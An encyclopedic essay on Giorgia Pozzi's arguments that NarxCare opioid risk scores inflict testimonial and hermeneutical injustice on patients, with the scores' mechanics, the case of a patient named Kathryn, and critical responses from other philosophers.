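# Giorgia Pozzi on epistemic injustice and medical AI: reception and influence

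## The opioid risk scores and Pozzi's two arguments

Giorgia Pozzi is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where she completed her doctorate in 2024. In two papers published in January 2023, *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* and *Automated opioid risk scores*, she argued that software that rates American patients' risk of misusing opioids wrongs them as knowers, in addition to any effect on their treatment.

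The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the idea of epistemic injustice, or wronging someone as a knower, in her 2007 book of that name, which describes two kinds. Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity, as when a doctor plays down a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a person cannot understand or communicate her own experience because shared concepts are missing or do not fit it. Before medicine recognised postpartum depression, women who had it lacked a name for their condition and often felt ashamed of failing as mothers. Fricker's example of a concept that does not fit is a gay man in the 1950s, who had a word for what he was, but the meaning society gave it did not match the person he knew himself to be. Pozzi's argument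 relies on this kind of misfit, because people in American clinics already have the word "addiction".

### Prescription databases and risk scores

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Pharmacies report the drug, quantity and date, and who prescribed, dispensed and received it. The law professor Jennifer Oliva, whose article *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) supplies much of Pozzi's material, writes that New York set up the first such program in 1914 and that the states that followed used carbon-paper forms for decades. Justice Department grants after 2003 paid for electronic versions, and all fifty states have now authorised one.

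NarxCare is a commercial platform that condenses the database record into numerical scores. Its predecessor, NARxCHECK, came from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. Appriss Health bought NARxCHECK in 2014, expanded it, and took the name Bamboo Health in 2021. The company dominates the market, but a doctor who opens a PDMP does not necessarily see a score. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 40 states and territories use the company to run their databases, while more than 20 states use NarxCare itself.

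The platform produces two sorts of score, both on a scale from 000 to 999, and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) explains how they are calculated. Three "Narx Scores" cover narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. For narcotics, the software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, total dose and days of overlapping prescriptions over four periods, the longest being two years. It converts each count to a rank against other patients in the state, then takes a weighted average in which dose makes up half. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions. In the manual's worked example, a patient's ranks average 63 and she has two active narcotic prescriptions, so her score is 632. This calculation involves no machine learning and could be done by hand with the ranking tables.

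The Overdose Risk Score, by contrast, comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of how likely an outcome is. The company fitted the current model to more than 5,000 accidental overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, with 500,000 other patients for comparison. Of its ten inputs, a history of medication for opioid addiction carries the most weight (30%), followed by the number of high-risk prescriptions in the past year (19%), male gender (16%) and the number of pharmacies (10%). An earlier company tutorial, *Overdose Risk Score*, describes testing more than 70 database variables with "machine learning and logistic regression" on Ohio deaths from 2014.

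One of the two kinds of score uses machine learning, but only in a modest sense. This matters because Pozzi aims her argument at epistemically opaque systems, whose users cannot inspect or check the steps from input to output. She describes software that rewrites its own rules as data comes in and grows too complex for a human mind to follow. In a footnote she sets aside simple methods such as linear regression as usually interpretable. A ten-input logistic regression looks much closer to those simple methods. Commercial secrecy was the main reason doctors could not check the calculation. Pozzi also counts secrecy as a source of opacity, and she holds that the source makes no difference to the people who face it. She could not have read the manual, whose first version appeared eight months after her papers.

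### Which inputs raise a score

Critics name several inputs that would penalise people for being poor, rural or ill. Most of the evidence that the scores use them comes from marketing by the company that makes NarxCare. Its 2019 product sheet, for example, states that NarxCare's predictive scores "may include" medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. The company has since denied much of this, first to WIRED for *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) and later in its FAQ.

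| Input | Why critics think it counts | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prescribers and pharmacies | The company lists both | Both feed the Narx Scores; the pharmacy count also feeds the Overdose Risk Score |
| Distance travelled | A company blog post of 2018, which Oliva cites | It told WIRED that it does not use distance |
| Payment method | A company presentation of 2017 that ties cash payment to overdose death | Bamboo Health leaves payment method out of its analytics |
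| Criminal history | The 2019 product sheet; some states also keep such records in their PDMPs | NarxCare has never contained it |
| Sexual trauma | Oliva reports it for several states, but the sources in her footnote concern criminal and child-welfare records | NarxCare has never contained it |

Only the first row is undisputed. The product sheet and the later denials can both be true if, as a spokesperson told WIRED, the company built the Overdose Risk Score to accept outside data and no state ever used that option. The manual's ten inputs are consistent with that account. But the first row alone supports much of the complaint, because people with serious illnesses see many doctors. WIRED cites a study in which cancer patients made up 20% of those most likely to be flagged for "doctor shopping".

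When Pozzi wrote, the company had not published the full list of inputs or their weights, and its internal validation studies were not open to review. It now gives its clients the full list and the weights. Patients still cannot open their own NarxCare report, though they can ask the state for the prescription data behind it.

Oliva argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has the power to regulate the scores as medical devices and should make the company show that they are safe and effective. PDMPs began as policing tools, and the Drug Enforcement Administration still searches them for doctors who prescribe too much. A doctor who keeps prescribing to a flagged patient risks being investigated or losing her licence. A doctor who cuts the patient off risks claims for malpractice or discrimination, but surveys that Oliva cites suggest doctors see more legal danger in prescribing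 too much than too little. State mandates add to the pressure, although they require doctors only to consult the database, not to follow a score. Oliva also objects that NarxCare's success is measured without tracking what happens to patients after their doctors stop prescribing. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA over the Overdose Risk Score, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

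### Kathryn

Both of Pozzi's papers centre on one patient, Kathryn, whom WIRED identified by her middle name. She was a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. She managed it partly with opioids. In July 2020 a hospital admitted her in severe pain and gave her opioids intravenously. On the fourth day a staff member told her that some scores in her chart were very high, that her prescriptions made it obvious she needed a different kind of help, and that she would get no more opioids. The hospital sent her home still in pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist ended their relationship by letter, citing "a report from the NarxCare database".

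Kathryn had one other doctor, a psychiatrist, who prescribed her a sedative for post-traumatic stress. Combining such drugs with opioids is a known overdose risk. But she eventually came to think that her two dogs' prescriptions were the main explanation. Vets had prescribed them opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, and pharmacies file animal prescriptions under the owner's name, so her record apparently resembled that of someone collecting drugs from many doctors. Appriss called such cases "very rare". A year later she was still trying to clear her record, and the psychiatrist was her only doctor.

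If Kathryn is right about the dogs, the problem began in the database, before any algorithm used the data. A doctor reading the raw entries would have seen the same misleading list, but she would also have had a fair chance of noticing that some of the prescribers were vets, which a three-digit score does not show.

### The testimonial argument

Pozzi starts from the difficulty doctors face in assessing chronic pain. Unlike a broken bone, which shows on an X-ray, chronic pain often leaves nothing to see, so the patient's word is the main evidence and the doctor has to judge how far to trust it. Hearers in this position look for what Fricker calls a marker of trustworthiness, a sign they use to judge whether to believe a speaker. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker, and women could not have it.

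Pozzi's central claim is that doctors now use the risk score in this way. The score looks objective, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over other evidence. A high score therefore counts against the patient before she speaks.

She then argues that a risk score alone cannot justify distrusting a patient. The score rests on correlations across a population. People who see many prescribers, for instance, may be more likely to misuse opioids, but it does not follow that a particular patient who sees many prescribers misuses them. Pozzi calls this inference illegitimate "without further consideration" of the patient's own situation. The qualification matters because ordinary medicine applies population statistics to individuals every day. Her objection is to doctors who rely on the score alone, and so discount a patient's account for a reason that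 has no bearing on her honesty. She accepts that a doctor with valid grounds for distrust commits no injustice.

Fricker's definition also requires prejudice about social identity, and it is not obvious that a numerical score involves any. Pozzi answers that the prejudice enters through the score's inputs. If criminal history raises a patient's score, then heavier policing of racial minorities lowers their credibility with their doctors. This is the weakest step in her argument, because the company denies using criminal history as an input.

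In the last step, the injustice becomes structural. Colleagues can notice and correct one prejudiced doctor, but a score follows the patient from clinic to clinic, and no single doctor can change it. Pozzi takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson the idea that exclusion is structural when institutions shut people out without anyone having to decide to. She calls the result a "contestability vacuum", drawing on John Symons and Ramón Alvarado's work on data science.

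The case of another patient in WIRED's report tests this step. Ryan Ward, of Florida, takes buprenorphine, an opioid that treats addiction and sharply cuts the risk of death. When his usual pharmacy stopped stocking it in 2018, six others turned him away. A pharmacist at a seventh saw his very high Overdose Risk Score but filled the prescription, reasoning that it made no sense to try to prevent overdose by withholding a drug that prevents it. An individual professional can therefore overrule the score, but she could not remove it, and three years later other pharmacies were still refusing him. Pozzi's claim holds up well for the score itself, though less well for the decisions people make with it.

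### The hermeneutical argument

The second argument concerns what the score means. Pozzi adapts three conditions from Alistair Wardrope's work on hermeneutical injustice and argues that the opioid scores meet all of them.

**Unwarranted epistemic privilege** is authority over what counts as knowledge that its holder has not earned and that others cannot contest. A doctor who interprets a CT scan, by contrast, has earned authority through training and experience. In Pozzi's view, NarxCare determines in practice what "high risk of misuse" means. People at the company chose the inputs, the thresholds and the goal, all of which involve value judgements, and neither patients nor doctors can see or change those choices. A doctor who learns something relevant cannot feed it back into the score, so what a red flag means in practice can drift away from the medical definition of addiction. Following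 Oliva, Pozzi adds that if the goal is fewer prescriptions, a flag can count as a success even when the patient was never at risk.

The company's documents give this some support. The 2019 sheet for NarxCare equates higher Narx Scores with "higher risk and misuse". In the current manual, Bamboo Health says that the same scores summarize a patient's exposure to controlled drugs, and that the Overdose Risk Score measures how closely the patient resembles people who died of an accidental overdose. Neither description means that the patient is addicted, yet Kathryn's hospital seems to have read her numbers that way. So part of the drift happens among the people reading the scores, and clearer labelling might reduce it.

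**Impaired understanding and communication.** Patients cannot find out why the system flagged them, and their doctors cannot tell them. Pozzi draws on interviews with clinicians to argue that patients and doctors also stop talking openly. Kathryn is an awkward example of this condition because, as Pozzi acknowledges, she worked out a plausible reason for her score, which had to do with her dogs. She had first lacked information, and then the power to get the record corrected. Fricker's cases involve a deeper problem, a missing or ill-fitting concept. Pozzi can reply that the hospital applied the concept of addiction to someone it did not fit, but that complaint comes close to the testimonial one, because Kathryn knew she was not addicted and nobody believed her.

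**Disadvantage to marginalised groups.** Pozzi identifies epistemic, moral and practical harms: the patient's knowledge is disregarded, the flag adds to existing stigma, and the patient may go without pain relief. She argues that women receive higher scores than men by default because the system treats sexual trauma as a risk factor, but the published Overdose Risk Score has no such input and rates men higher. Its most heavily weighted input, however, is past treatment for opioid addiction, so it openly marks out one of the most stigmatised groups of patients in medicine.

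Pozzi calls the combined effect automated hermeneutical appropriation: a system establishes shared meanings without human oversight, so that patients and doctors can neither understand nor correct them. She thinks doctors suffer an injustice of their own. She applies a test from Morten Byskov, who holds that people are wronged as knowers only if they are affected by decisions they cannot influence. Doctors formally make the final decision on a prescription, but they cannot make it independently of a score they do not understand, and they take the blame if things go wrong. Pozzi adds that the injury to doctors is not comparable to the injury to patients.

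The doctors' position also explains why Pozzi rejects Fricker's remedy. Fricker hopes that a virtuous hearer, alert to what a speaker may struggle to express, can make up for some of the injustice. Pozzi replies that this works only in encounters between humans. A doctor who listens carefully still cannot see why the score is high, and runs a legal risk by ignoring it.

### Prescription records or algorithmic scores?

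Pozzi relies mainly on three studies for evidence of how clinicians behave. Christi Hildebran and colleagues published interviews with clinicians in 2014 and 2016, from which Pozzi quotes two doctors. One kept his use of the PDMP secret from patients and called it a game of cat and mouse. The other would leave the room, fetch the patient's report, and confront anyone who seemed to be lying. The third study, by Gillian Leichtling and colleagues (2017), found clinicians refusing to prescribe to new patients with "worrisome PDMP profiles", except for acute conditions they could verify. That exception fits the testimonial argument, since the PDMP profile outweighs the patient's word when pain leaves no visible trace.

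None of the passages she quotes mentions an algorithmic score. They refer to the PDMP, its reports and its profiles, which may be only lists of prescriptions. The 2014 study also came out before Appriss bought NARxCHECK. Pozzi nevertheless describes the secretive doctor as failing to scrutinise "the risk score". She uses "PDMP" both for the databases and for the scoring software built on them, which makes the two easy to conflate. A passage that Oliva quotes from Leichtling's study does mention scores. It says that clinicians dropped established patients over worrisome profiles and over high scores on opioid risk screening. It lists the two separately, which suggests that the scores came from a screening questionnaire and not from the database.

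Her other evidence has the same limit. In a survey that Oliva cites, more than half of opioid patients reported feeling criminalised, stigmatised or humiliated, but the questions were about PDMPs in general. The studies that Pozzi offers as proof that automated systems are changing medical practice include an analysis of calls to an Australian helpline, but Bamboo Health states that all of NarxCare's clients are in the United States.

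The studies therefore support part of Pozzi's case. They show clinicians treating database information as a marker of trustworthiness, and hiding it from patients or using it against them. This could be testimonial injustice even without an algorithm. The studies do not support her claims that doctors defer to a number they cannot interpret, or that software has changed what "high risk" means, because those claims depend on a score. A doctor can read a list of prescriptions aloud and ask about each entry, and the patient can answer. Kathryn's case is essentially the only evidence in Pozzi's papers about the scores themselves, and the hospital worker who told Kathryn about her scores mentioned her prescriptions in the next sentence.

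## Whether the wrong to knowers is separate from unfair outcomes

Kathryn lost her pain relief and then her gynaecologist, and both losses would have hurt her even if the hospital had believed her. Pozzi holds that the disbelief was a separate wrong. She relies on *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, in which the philosophers Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue that data-driven software can harm people as knowers even when it does them no other harm. If they are right, a hospital could give Kathryn her medication back and still owe her something. Otherwise, Pozzi's papers mostly use new vocabulary for the familiar problem of patients going without care because of a bad score.

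### Harm without loss

Philosophers use "epistemic injustice" in two ways. Some, such as David Coady, include the unfair distribution of goods like schooling and information. Symons and Alvarado follow Fricker in treating it as discrimination, in which someone takes a person to be a worse knower than she is. Unfair distribution and this kind of discrimination usually occur together, but Symons and Alvarado use an example from a television comedy to show that one can occur without the other.

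In *Everybody Hates Chris*, a black teenager attends a mostly white school, where his teacher assumes that he is less capable than his classmates and comes from a troubled home. She therefore gives him extra help, and even applies on his behalf for a scholarship reserved for children of single parents who rent. When Chris tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." He receives more of her time than other pupils do, and perhaps money too, but she will not believe him about his own family. He has a complaint even though he is better off, so it cannot be about his share of the goods. Symons and Alvarado accept that someone in his position might decide that the help was worth the condescension, but reply that he could only decide this if he first recognised the condescension as a harm.

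For Symons and Alvarado, a person suffers an epistemic harm when someone incorrectly lowers her standing as a knower or as a source of testimony. The harm becomes an injustice when it happens because she holds a marginal or subordinate position. This is looser than Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice, which requires prejudice about social identity, so it lets them find injustice among fairly privileged people. They imagine a university dean who must decide whether to match a rival's offer to an art historian. The head of department insists that losing the art historian would be serious. The dean's analytics software, whose methods are a trade secret, rates it as no loss, possibly because it relies on citation counts and leaves out the exhibition catalogues that art historians value. The dean follows the software. The department head keeps the same job and salary, but the dean has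 used a measure unsuited to the field to overrule an expert. If the dean had relied on an outside consultant with a checklist and no knowledge of art history, the mistake would be obvious, and the department head could have objected to the checklist.

Symons and Alvarado concede that if the software judged art historians better than the department head could, the head should defer to it and would suffer no epistemic harm. So the harm depends on how reliable the system is, though not on what the victim loses. The same must hold for opioid scores. To show that doctors wrong patients by trusting a score over the patients' word, Pozzi needs some view of how much trust the score deserves.

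### Glenn Rodriguez and the parole score

The main example in Symons and Alvarado's article comes from criminal justice. Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York, had a model record of rehabilitation, but the parole board turned him down. It cited his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The program works partly from a questionnaire, some of which an evaluator fills in, and its maker treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

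Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other inmates and concluded that one answer was probably pushing his score up. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system to ask for a reassessment, but nothing changed.

Symons and Alvarado find two wrongs here. At first Rodriguez could not understand what had happened to him, which they call hermeneutical injustice. Later the authorities trusted the score more than a supervisor who dealt with him directly, which harmed the supervisor's standing as a witness. The parole board and Rodriguez's lawyer could not see how COMPAS worked either. Symons and Alvarado accept that this diminished them as knowers but deny it was unjust, because they took part voluntarily and the decision was not about them.

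The case has some weaknesses as support for the general argument. Rodriguez was denied parole, so his case cannot show that epistemic harm matters when nothing else goes wrong. Only the examples of the schoolboy and the department head can support that claim. It is also unclear that Rodriguez suffered hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense. One of her central examples is sexual harassment, which women found hard to describe or protest against before it had a name. Rodriguez understood the idea of an unfair score but did not know the weights used to calculate his, which the company could easily have given him. The same objection applies to Pozzi's account of Kathryn.

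Symons and Alvarado also suggest that harms of this kind are specific to data-driven technology, because no amount of education would let a person understand how it works. Their own case does not support this, since they identify trade secrecy as the root of the injustice to Rodriguez, and a company can also keep a paper checklist secret.

### What Pozzi takes and what she adds

Pozzi takes from Symons and Alvarado the claim that Kathryn's treatment can't be fully described in terms of how goods were distributed, and the idea that people need some way to answer an opaque system. She calls the lack of one a "contestability vacuum", a term that appears to be her own. She puts it in quotation marks and cites Symons and Alvarado for the point, but it does not occur in their accepted manuscript. They write of people left "without epistemic recourse", and they quote the geographer Rob Kitchin,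 who described such systems as "generally closed to recourse".

Some computer scientists now distinguish recourse from contestation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines a person who seeks recourse as someone who accepts that a decision was correct but wants to reverse it, and a person who contests a decision as someone who believes it was wrong. A pain patient who gave up one of her doctors might lower her score, which would be recourse, but this would not address her claim that the score had misdescribed her. Pozzi uses the word "recourse", but she has inaccurate scores in mind, so her patients lack the ability to contest.

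Pozzi mainly adds to the account of how the harm comes about. In Symons and Alvarado's cases, someone in authority prefers a score to a person's word. In Pozzi's testimonial argument, the score also changes how the doctor hears the patient, because the doctor treats it as a marker of trustworthiness. This makes the clinic harder for the patient than the parole hearing was for Rodriguez in one respect, because he could point to a good prison record, while a patient with chronic pain may have little to offer except her word.

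In Symons and Alvarado's account of hermeneutical injustice, the victim cannot find out why a system has classed him as it has. Pozzi's second paper adds that the system may also change what the classification means. This claim is more ambitious and harder to prove. One prisoner's story is enough to show that somebody could not get an explanation, but showing a shift in shared meaning would require evidence that many doctors had come to understand and use the term differently.

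The two accounts also disagree about professionals. On Symons and Alvarado's reasoning, a doctor who consults a score she cannot check would resemble the parole board, which they consider harmed but not wronged. Pozzi counts doctors as wronged too. Her view has some support, because legal pressure makes a doctor's part in the process less voluntary than the board's, and the outcome also affects the doctor.

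### A score with equal error rates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a system's errors and outcomes are justly distributed, and researchers often assess it by comparing rates across groups. In one of the best-known cases, journalists reported in 2016 that COMPAS's errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and several statisticians then attacked their method. Symons and Alvarado side with the statisticians, while allowing that the question may be more complicated. Their argument hardly depends on who was right, because Rodriguez could not check or challenge his score, and that would still be true if COMPAS had the same error rates for every group.

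An invented example illustrates the point for opioid scores. Two groups of 1,000 patients, divided by, say, race or sex, ask for opioids. In each group 100 patients misuse the drugs and 900 do not, and the score produces the same results for both groups.

| In each group | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse opioids | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not misuse opioids | 90 | 810 | 900 |
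| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The score catches 80% of the patients who misuse opioids and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. A flag also carries the same information in both groups, since 80 of the 170 flagged patients, or 47%, misuse the drugs. By all the usual comparisons between groups this score is fair. (The numbers come out so neatly because misuse is equally common in the two groups. Where it is not, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all of these rates at once, which was a large part of the argument over COMPAS.)

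Now suppose that every wrongly flagged patient truthfully tells her doctor that she takes her medication as prescribed, and that the doctors treat a flag as sufficient reason to disbelieve her. In each group, the doctors disbelieve 90 honest patients, more than the 80 they are right to doubt. If the honest patients cannot see or challenge the score, they cannot correct the mistake, and the equality between the groups does not help them.

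The flag still gives a doctor good reason to ask more questions, because it raises the chance of misuse from 10% to 47%. Imagine one clinic where doctors ask those questions and an honest patient's answers can satisfy them, and another where nothing she says makes any difference. The table is the same for both clinics, so comparing error rates cannot distinguish them. This is the strongest support for treating the wrong to knowers as separate, although an invented case cannot show how often real clinics are like the second one.

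It is less clear that the second clinic commits an epistemic injustice. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and here the score treats the two groups alike. Pozzi traces the prejudice to inputs such as criminal history, but such inputs would often produce unequal error rates. If they are the source of the injustice, a score that passed the fairness tests might lack the feature that would make it unjust. Symons and Alvarado's looser definition avoids this problem because patients are subordinate to doctors whatever their race or sex. But many ordinary mistakes, such as a doctor trusting a poor laboratory test, would then count as injustices too.

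A better answer for Pozzi is that everyone in both groups is asking for opioids, and people who do that already face stigma. A comparison by race or sex cannot detect a disadvantage that all the patients in it share. A fairness researcher could respond by comparing different groups, such as cancer patients and everyone else. That would uncover some of the harm, but it would still only count errors, without showing whether a patient could challenge one.

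A partial parallel is a real algorithm discussed in Hardalupas (2024), *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*. American hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because healthcare providers spent less on them. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of black patients among those recommended for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

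Hardalupas argues that even the improved version gives patients no way to contribute their own understanding of what they need or to dispute the categories. So a score can become much fairer without improving patients' standing as knowers. The parallel is only partial, because Hardalupas describes doctors dismissing patients' accounts in favour of this score as a risk and gives no example of it happening.

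### Other accounts built on Fricker

Several philosophers have applied Fricker's ideas to AI, and they differ over who suffers the wrong and how. Stephanie Slack and Linda Barclay's *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2023) comes closest to Pozzi's testimonial argument. Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental state from data such as how she uses her phone. Slack and Barclay worry that psychiatrists will dismiss a patient, whose diagnosis already makes people doubt her, when her account of how she is conflicts with the data.

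Milano and Prunkl's *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* focuses on isolation. Their main example is online personalisation, where each person sees only the content a system has selected for her. A woman who sees advertisements for badly paid jobs cannot tell whether men see better ones. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation, meaning that people have little or no access to what others in their position experience. They point out that women developed the concept of sexual harassment by meeting and comparing their experiences, and that fragmentation removes the opportunity to do this. It can also stop people from applying a concept they already have. A rejected job applicant may know what discrimination is but be unable to tell that it happened to her.

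Milano and Prunkl distinguish their view from that of Symons and Alvarado, who blame opacity. The Rodriguez case suggests that this distinction is important. COMPAS was thoroughly opaque to him, but he lived among other people with COMPAS scores and made progress by comparing his own with theirs. Kathryn had no such group around her, and because patients cannot open their own NarxCare reports, even a well-organised group of them would have little to compare. Counting a failure to apply a concept as hermeneutical injustice also helps answer the objection that neither Kathryn nor Rodriguez lacked a concept. But it makes hermeneutical injustice hard to distinguish from simply not having the facts. Milano and Prunkl reduce this problem by adding that the impairment must fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

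A different worry is that AI could come to determine what counts as knowledge. In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) criticises the debate for focusing too much on particular harmful systems and looks for structural causes. Hardalupas summarises the problem as treating only statistically dominant information as relevant. Kathryn's dogs are an example. If their prescriptions did raise her scores, the true explanation was too unusual for a ranking against other patients in the state to account for.

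Hardalupas's own account starts from the philosopher Kristie Dotson's concept of contributory injustice, in which people understand their experience well but those in power choose to ignore that understanding. For instance, patients with lasting symptoms after COVID-19 worked out a description of "Long COVID" while doctors were still telling them that their experiences did not fit. Hardalupas argues that AI makes this worse through "epistemic calcification", in which a way of understanding a problem becomes hard to change once an institution has built it into its software. Developers choose the labels and the kinds of data at the start, and changing them later is slow and expensive.

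This describes Kathryn better than the standard form of hermeneutical injustice does, because she understood her situation but could not get anyone to act on it. It still doesn't fit her case exactly, because Dotson is concerned with whole ways of understanding, such as those disabled people have developed about their own lives, while Kathryn was mainly trying to correct a record.

Generative AI raises problems further from Pozzi's, since there is often no official weighing one person's word against a score. Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed discuss systems that produce text and images in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). The people wronged include groups whom the output misrepresents and users who get worse information because of who they are or which language they speak.

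### Later uses of Pozzi's papers

Hardalupas cites Pozzi only in lists of earlier work on epistemic injustice and AI, and builds on Dotson instead. The two would probably disagree about doctors. Pozzi regrets that the scores weaken doctors' ability to protect their patients, while Hardalupas is wary of relying on doctors for protection because they often subject patients to epistemic oppression.

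Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, share Pozzi's view that decision-support software can shut out medical staff as well as patients. Like Hardalupas, they distinguish between orders of epistemic oppression, a wider category than Fricker's two kinds of injustice. Pozzi says her paper on testimonial injustice offers no solutions, but Herzog and Branford propose a way of including patients and staff both when developers build a system and when hospitals use it. They want to take account of, among other things, patients' values, assumptions about good health and ways of living with disease, none of which appears in a prescription record.

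The clearest extension of Pozzi's work is her own paper with Santoni de Sio, *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026). It connects her work to meaningful human control, the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its results be traceable to responsible people. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that epistemic justice helps to make such control possible. The opioid scores suggest why. If a doctor discounts what her patient tells her, the patient's reasons don't affect the decision, even though a human formally makes it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also argue that meaningful human control, properly understood, is part of making medical AI more just. In their view, both aims require changes in who holds power over the development and use of these systems.

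## Whether the machine adds anything to ordinary medical prejudice

Doctors disbelieved patients in pain long before they had risk scores to consult. Pozzi herself cites research showing that doctors often underestimate women's pain, and that they undertreat black patients because of mistaken beliefs about their pain tolerance. A critic can therefore accept everything she writes about Kathryn and still doubt that the software did anything new. The *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which had published her paper on testimonial injustice, ran several commentaries on it in 2023, and Pozzi answered two later that year.

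### Prejudiced doctors and shared scores

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning: a perspective from psychiatry* (2023), George Gillett objects that traditional psychiatric practice is "far from a utopia" and that Pozzi's argument risks presenting it as free from epistemic injustice. Pozzi replied that she had never meant to suggest this. She does say in her paper that human judgements of credibility can be "just as biased" as automated ones.

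Gillett's charge has more force against Pozzi's claim that colleagues can correct a prejudiced doctor but not a score. In the same paper, she repeats Fricker's observation that some prejudices are so entrenched that people rarely detect them. Colleagues who share a doctor's prejudice will not correct it, so her contrast between doctors and scores holds better in hospitals where colleagues don't share the prejudice.

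Pozzi also takes Gillett to deny that injustice involving a machine is essentially different from other injustice. In her full reply, reprinted in her dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), she names two differences. One is scale, since a wrong score follows a patient from clinic to clinic.

An invented example shows what scale can add. Suppose each doctor disbelieves one honest patient in five, and doctors make these mistakes independently. The chance that three doctors in a row disbelieve the same honest patient is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or less than 1%. Now suppose all three defer to the same score, which is wrong about one honest patient in five. The average doctor is no worse than before, but all three now disbelieve the same 20% of honest patients, and seeing another doctor no longer helps those patients.

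Real doctors don't judge patients independently. A black patient may meet the same stereotype in every clinic, and a doctor who writes "drug-seeking" in a chart influences whoever reads it next. The more doctors already share their prejudices and their notes, the less a shared score adds. Professionals also don't always defer to a score, as Ryan Ward's seventh pharmacist showed. The difference in scale is therefore one of degree, and nobody in this exchange measures it. But a score can also flag people who might not have faced ordinary prejudice, such as the owner of two medicated dogs.

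The other difference is in how doctors check a patient's word. Pozzi writes that a doctor needs evidence from outside the system and must be able to use it to justify contradicting the score. Current practice does not seem to her to allow this. Pozzi and van den Hoven develop the idea in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care* (2023). They argue that doctors have a moral reason, other things being equal, to follow the most advanced technical support they have. A doctor who departs from it needs solid independent grounds, which she often cannot gather on the spot. One of their examples is a system that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care, where doctors have very little time.

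A doctor deciding whether to renew a prescription for chronic pain usually has time to read the prescriptions behind the score or telephone the previous prescriber. She may have no independent evidence of the pain, but by Pozzi's own account that was true before the software arrived. The score adds an official-looking reason for doubt, which she must justify setting aside. This changes her position, but less than losing the means to judge a patient's word would.

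Gillett and Pozzi agree on much. Gillett describes using machine learning in psychiatry to improve patients' understanding of their own condition, and Pozzi accepts that this could do good. She objects to a use in which the score becomes the most immediate basis for the doctor's decision. Both want developers to design medical systems explicitly for epistemic justice.

### Too much trust or too much legal risk

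Nguyen (2023), in *PDMP causes more than just testimonial injustice*, sees merit in Pozzi's argument but thinks it gives too little attention to automation bias, which Nguyen considers the core problem. If doctors simply trust computers too much, hospitals can train them to recognise what the systems cannot do. Nguyen also argues that the programs can harm patients physically.

Pozzi agrees about physical harm and points to Kathryn's case. She explains that she had concentrated on epistemic harm because people tend to overlook it. Her later work describes the medical danger more fully. Following Oliva, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that patients who lose their medication may develop serious mental illness, turn to illicit drugs or kill themselves.

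Pozzi holds that Nguyen, in pointing to automation bias, has identified only part of the problem. Training can correct a psychological tendency, but she argues that even a doctor who distrusted the software would find it extremely hard not to follow it, because doctors have few ways of checking whether a score is reliable and are "legally required to observe PDMP recommendations".

The legal claim is wrong as it stands. Pozzi cites Oliva for it, but requiring doctors to consult a database doesn't require them to follow a score. Pozzi was more careful in a footnote to her original paper, where she writes that the influence of these programs varies from state to state. By her count, thirteen states required healthcare workers to consult the records, while doctors in other states checked them only in cases that seemed suspicious. She also allows that automated programs might not yet be the predominant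 method.

By 2026 Pozzi had revised the claim. She and Santoni de Sio write that doctors can decide whether to prescribe, but that the regulations in many states leave them "implicitly bound" to follow the score. They quote clinicians who feared in 2024 that the threat of criminal liability might compromise their care of patients. They also describe the case as closer to automation bias than to algorithmic bias, with legal incentives as part of the cause. This concedes much to Nguyen but preserves the best part of Pozzi's reply, because training cannot remove a doctor's fear of losing her licence.

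But this reply makes the testimonial argument harder to defend. A doctor might distrust the score and fully believe her patient, but refuse to prescribe because she is afraid of an investigation. The patient goes without pain relief, but this is not testimonial injustice by Fricker's definition, because the doctor has given her all the credibility she deserves. The more Pozzi relies on legal pressure to explain what doctors do, the less she can infer from their conduct about whom they believe.

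Pozzi could answer that the patient's word still has no effect on the decision, so the institution has excluded the patient even though nobody doubts her. That would fit Anderson's account of structural exclusion, which Pozzi already uses. It would also shift the argument from what doctors think of patients to what institutions allow doctors to do. Nguyen's diagnosis has a similar gap. Hummel (2026) points out in *Privilege Under Review* that discounting a patient's word through automation bias is not clearly epistemic injustice unless prejudice lies behind it.

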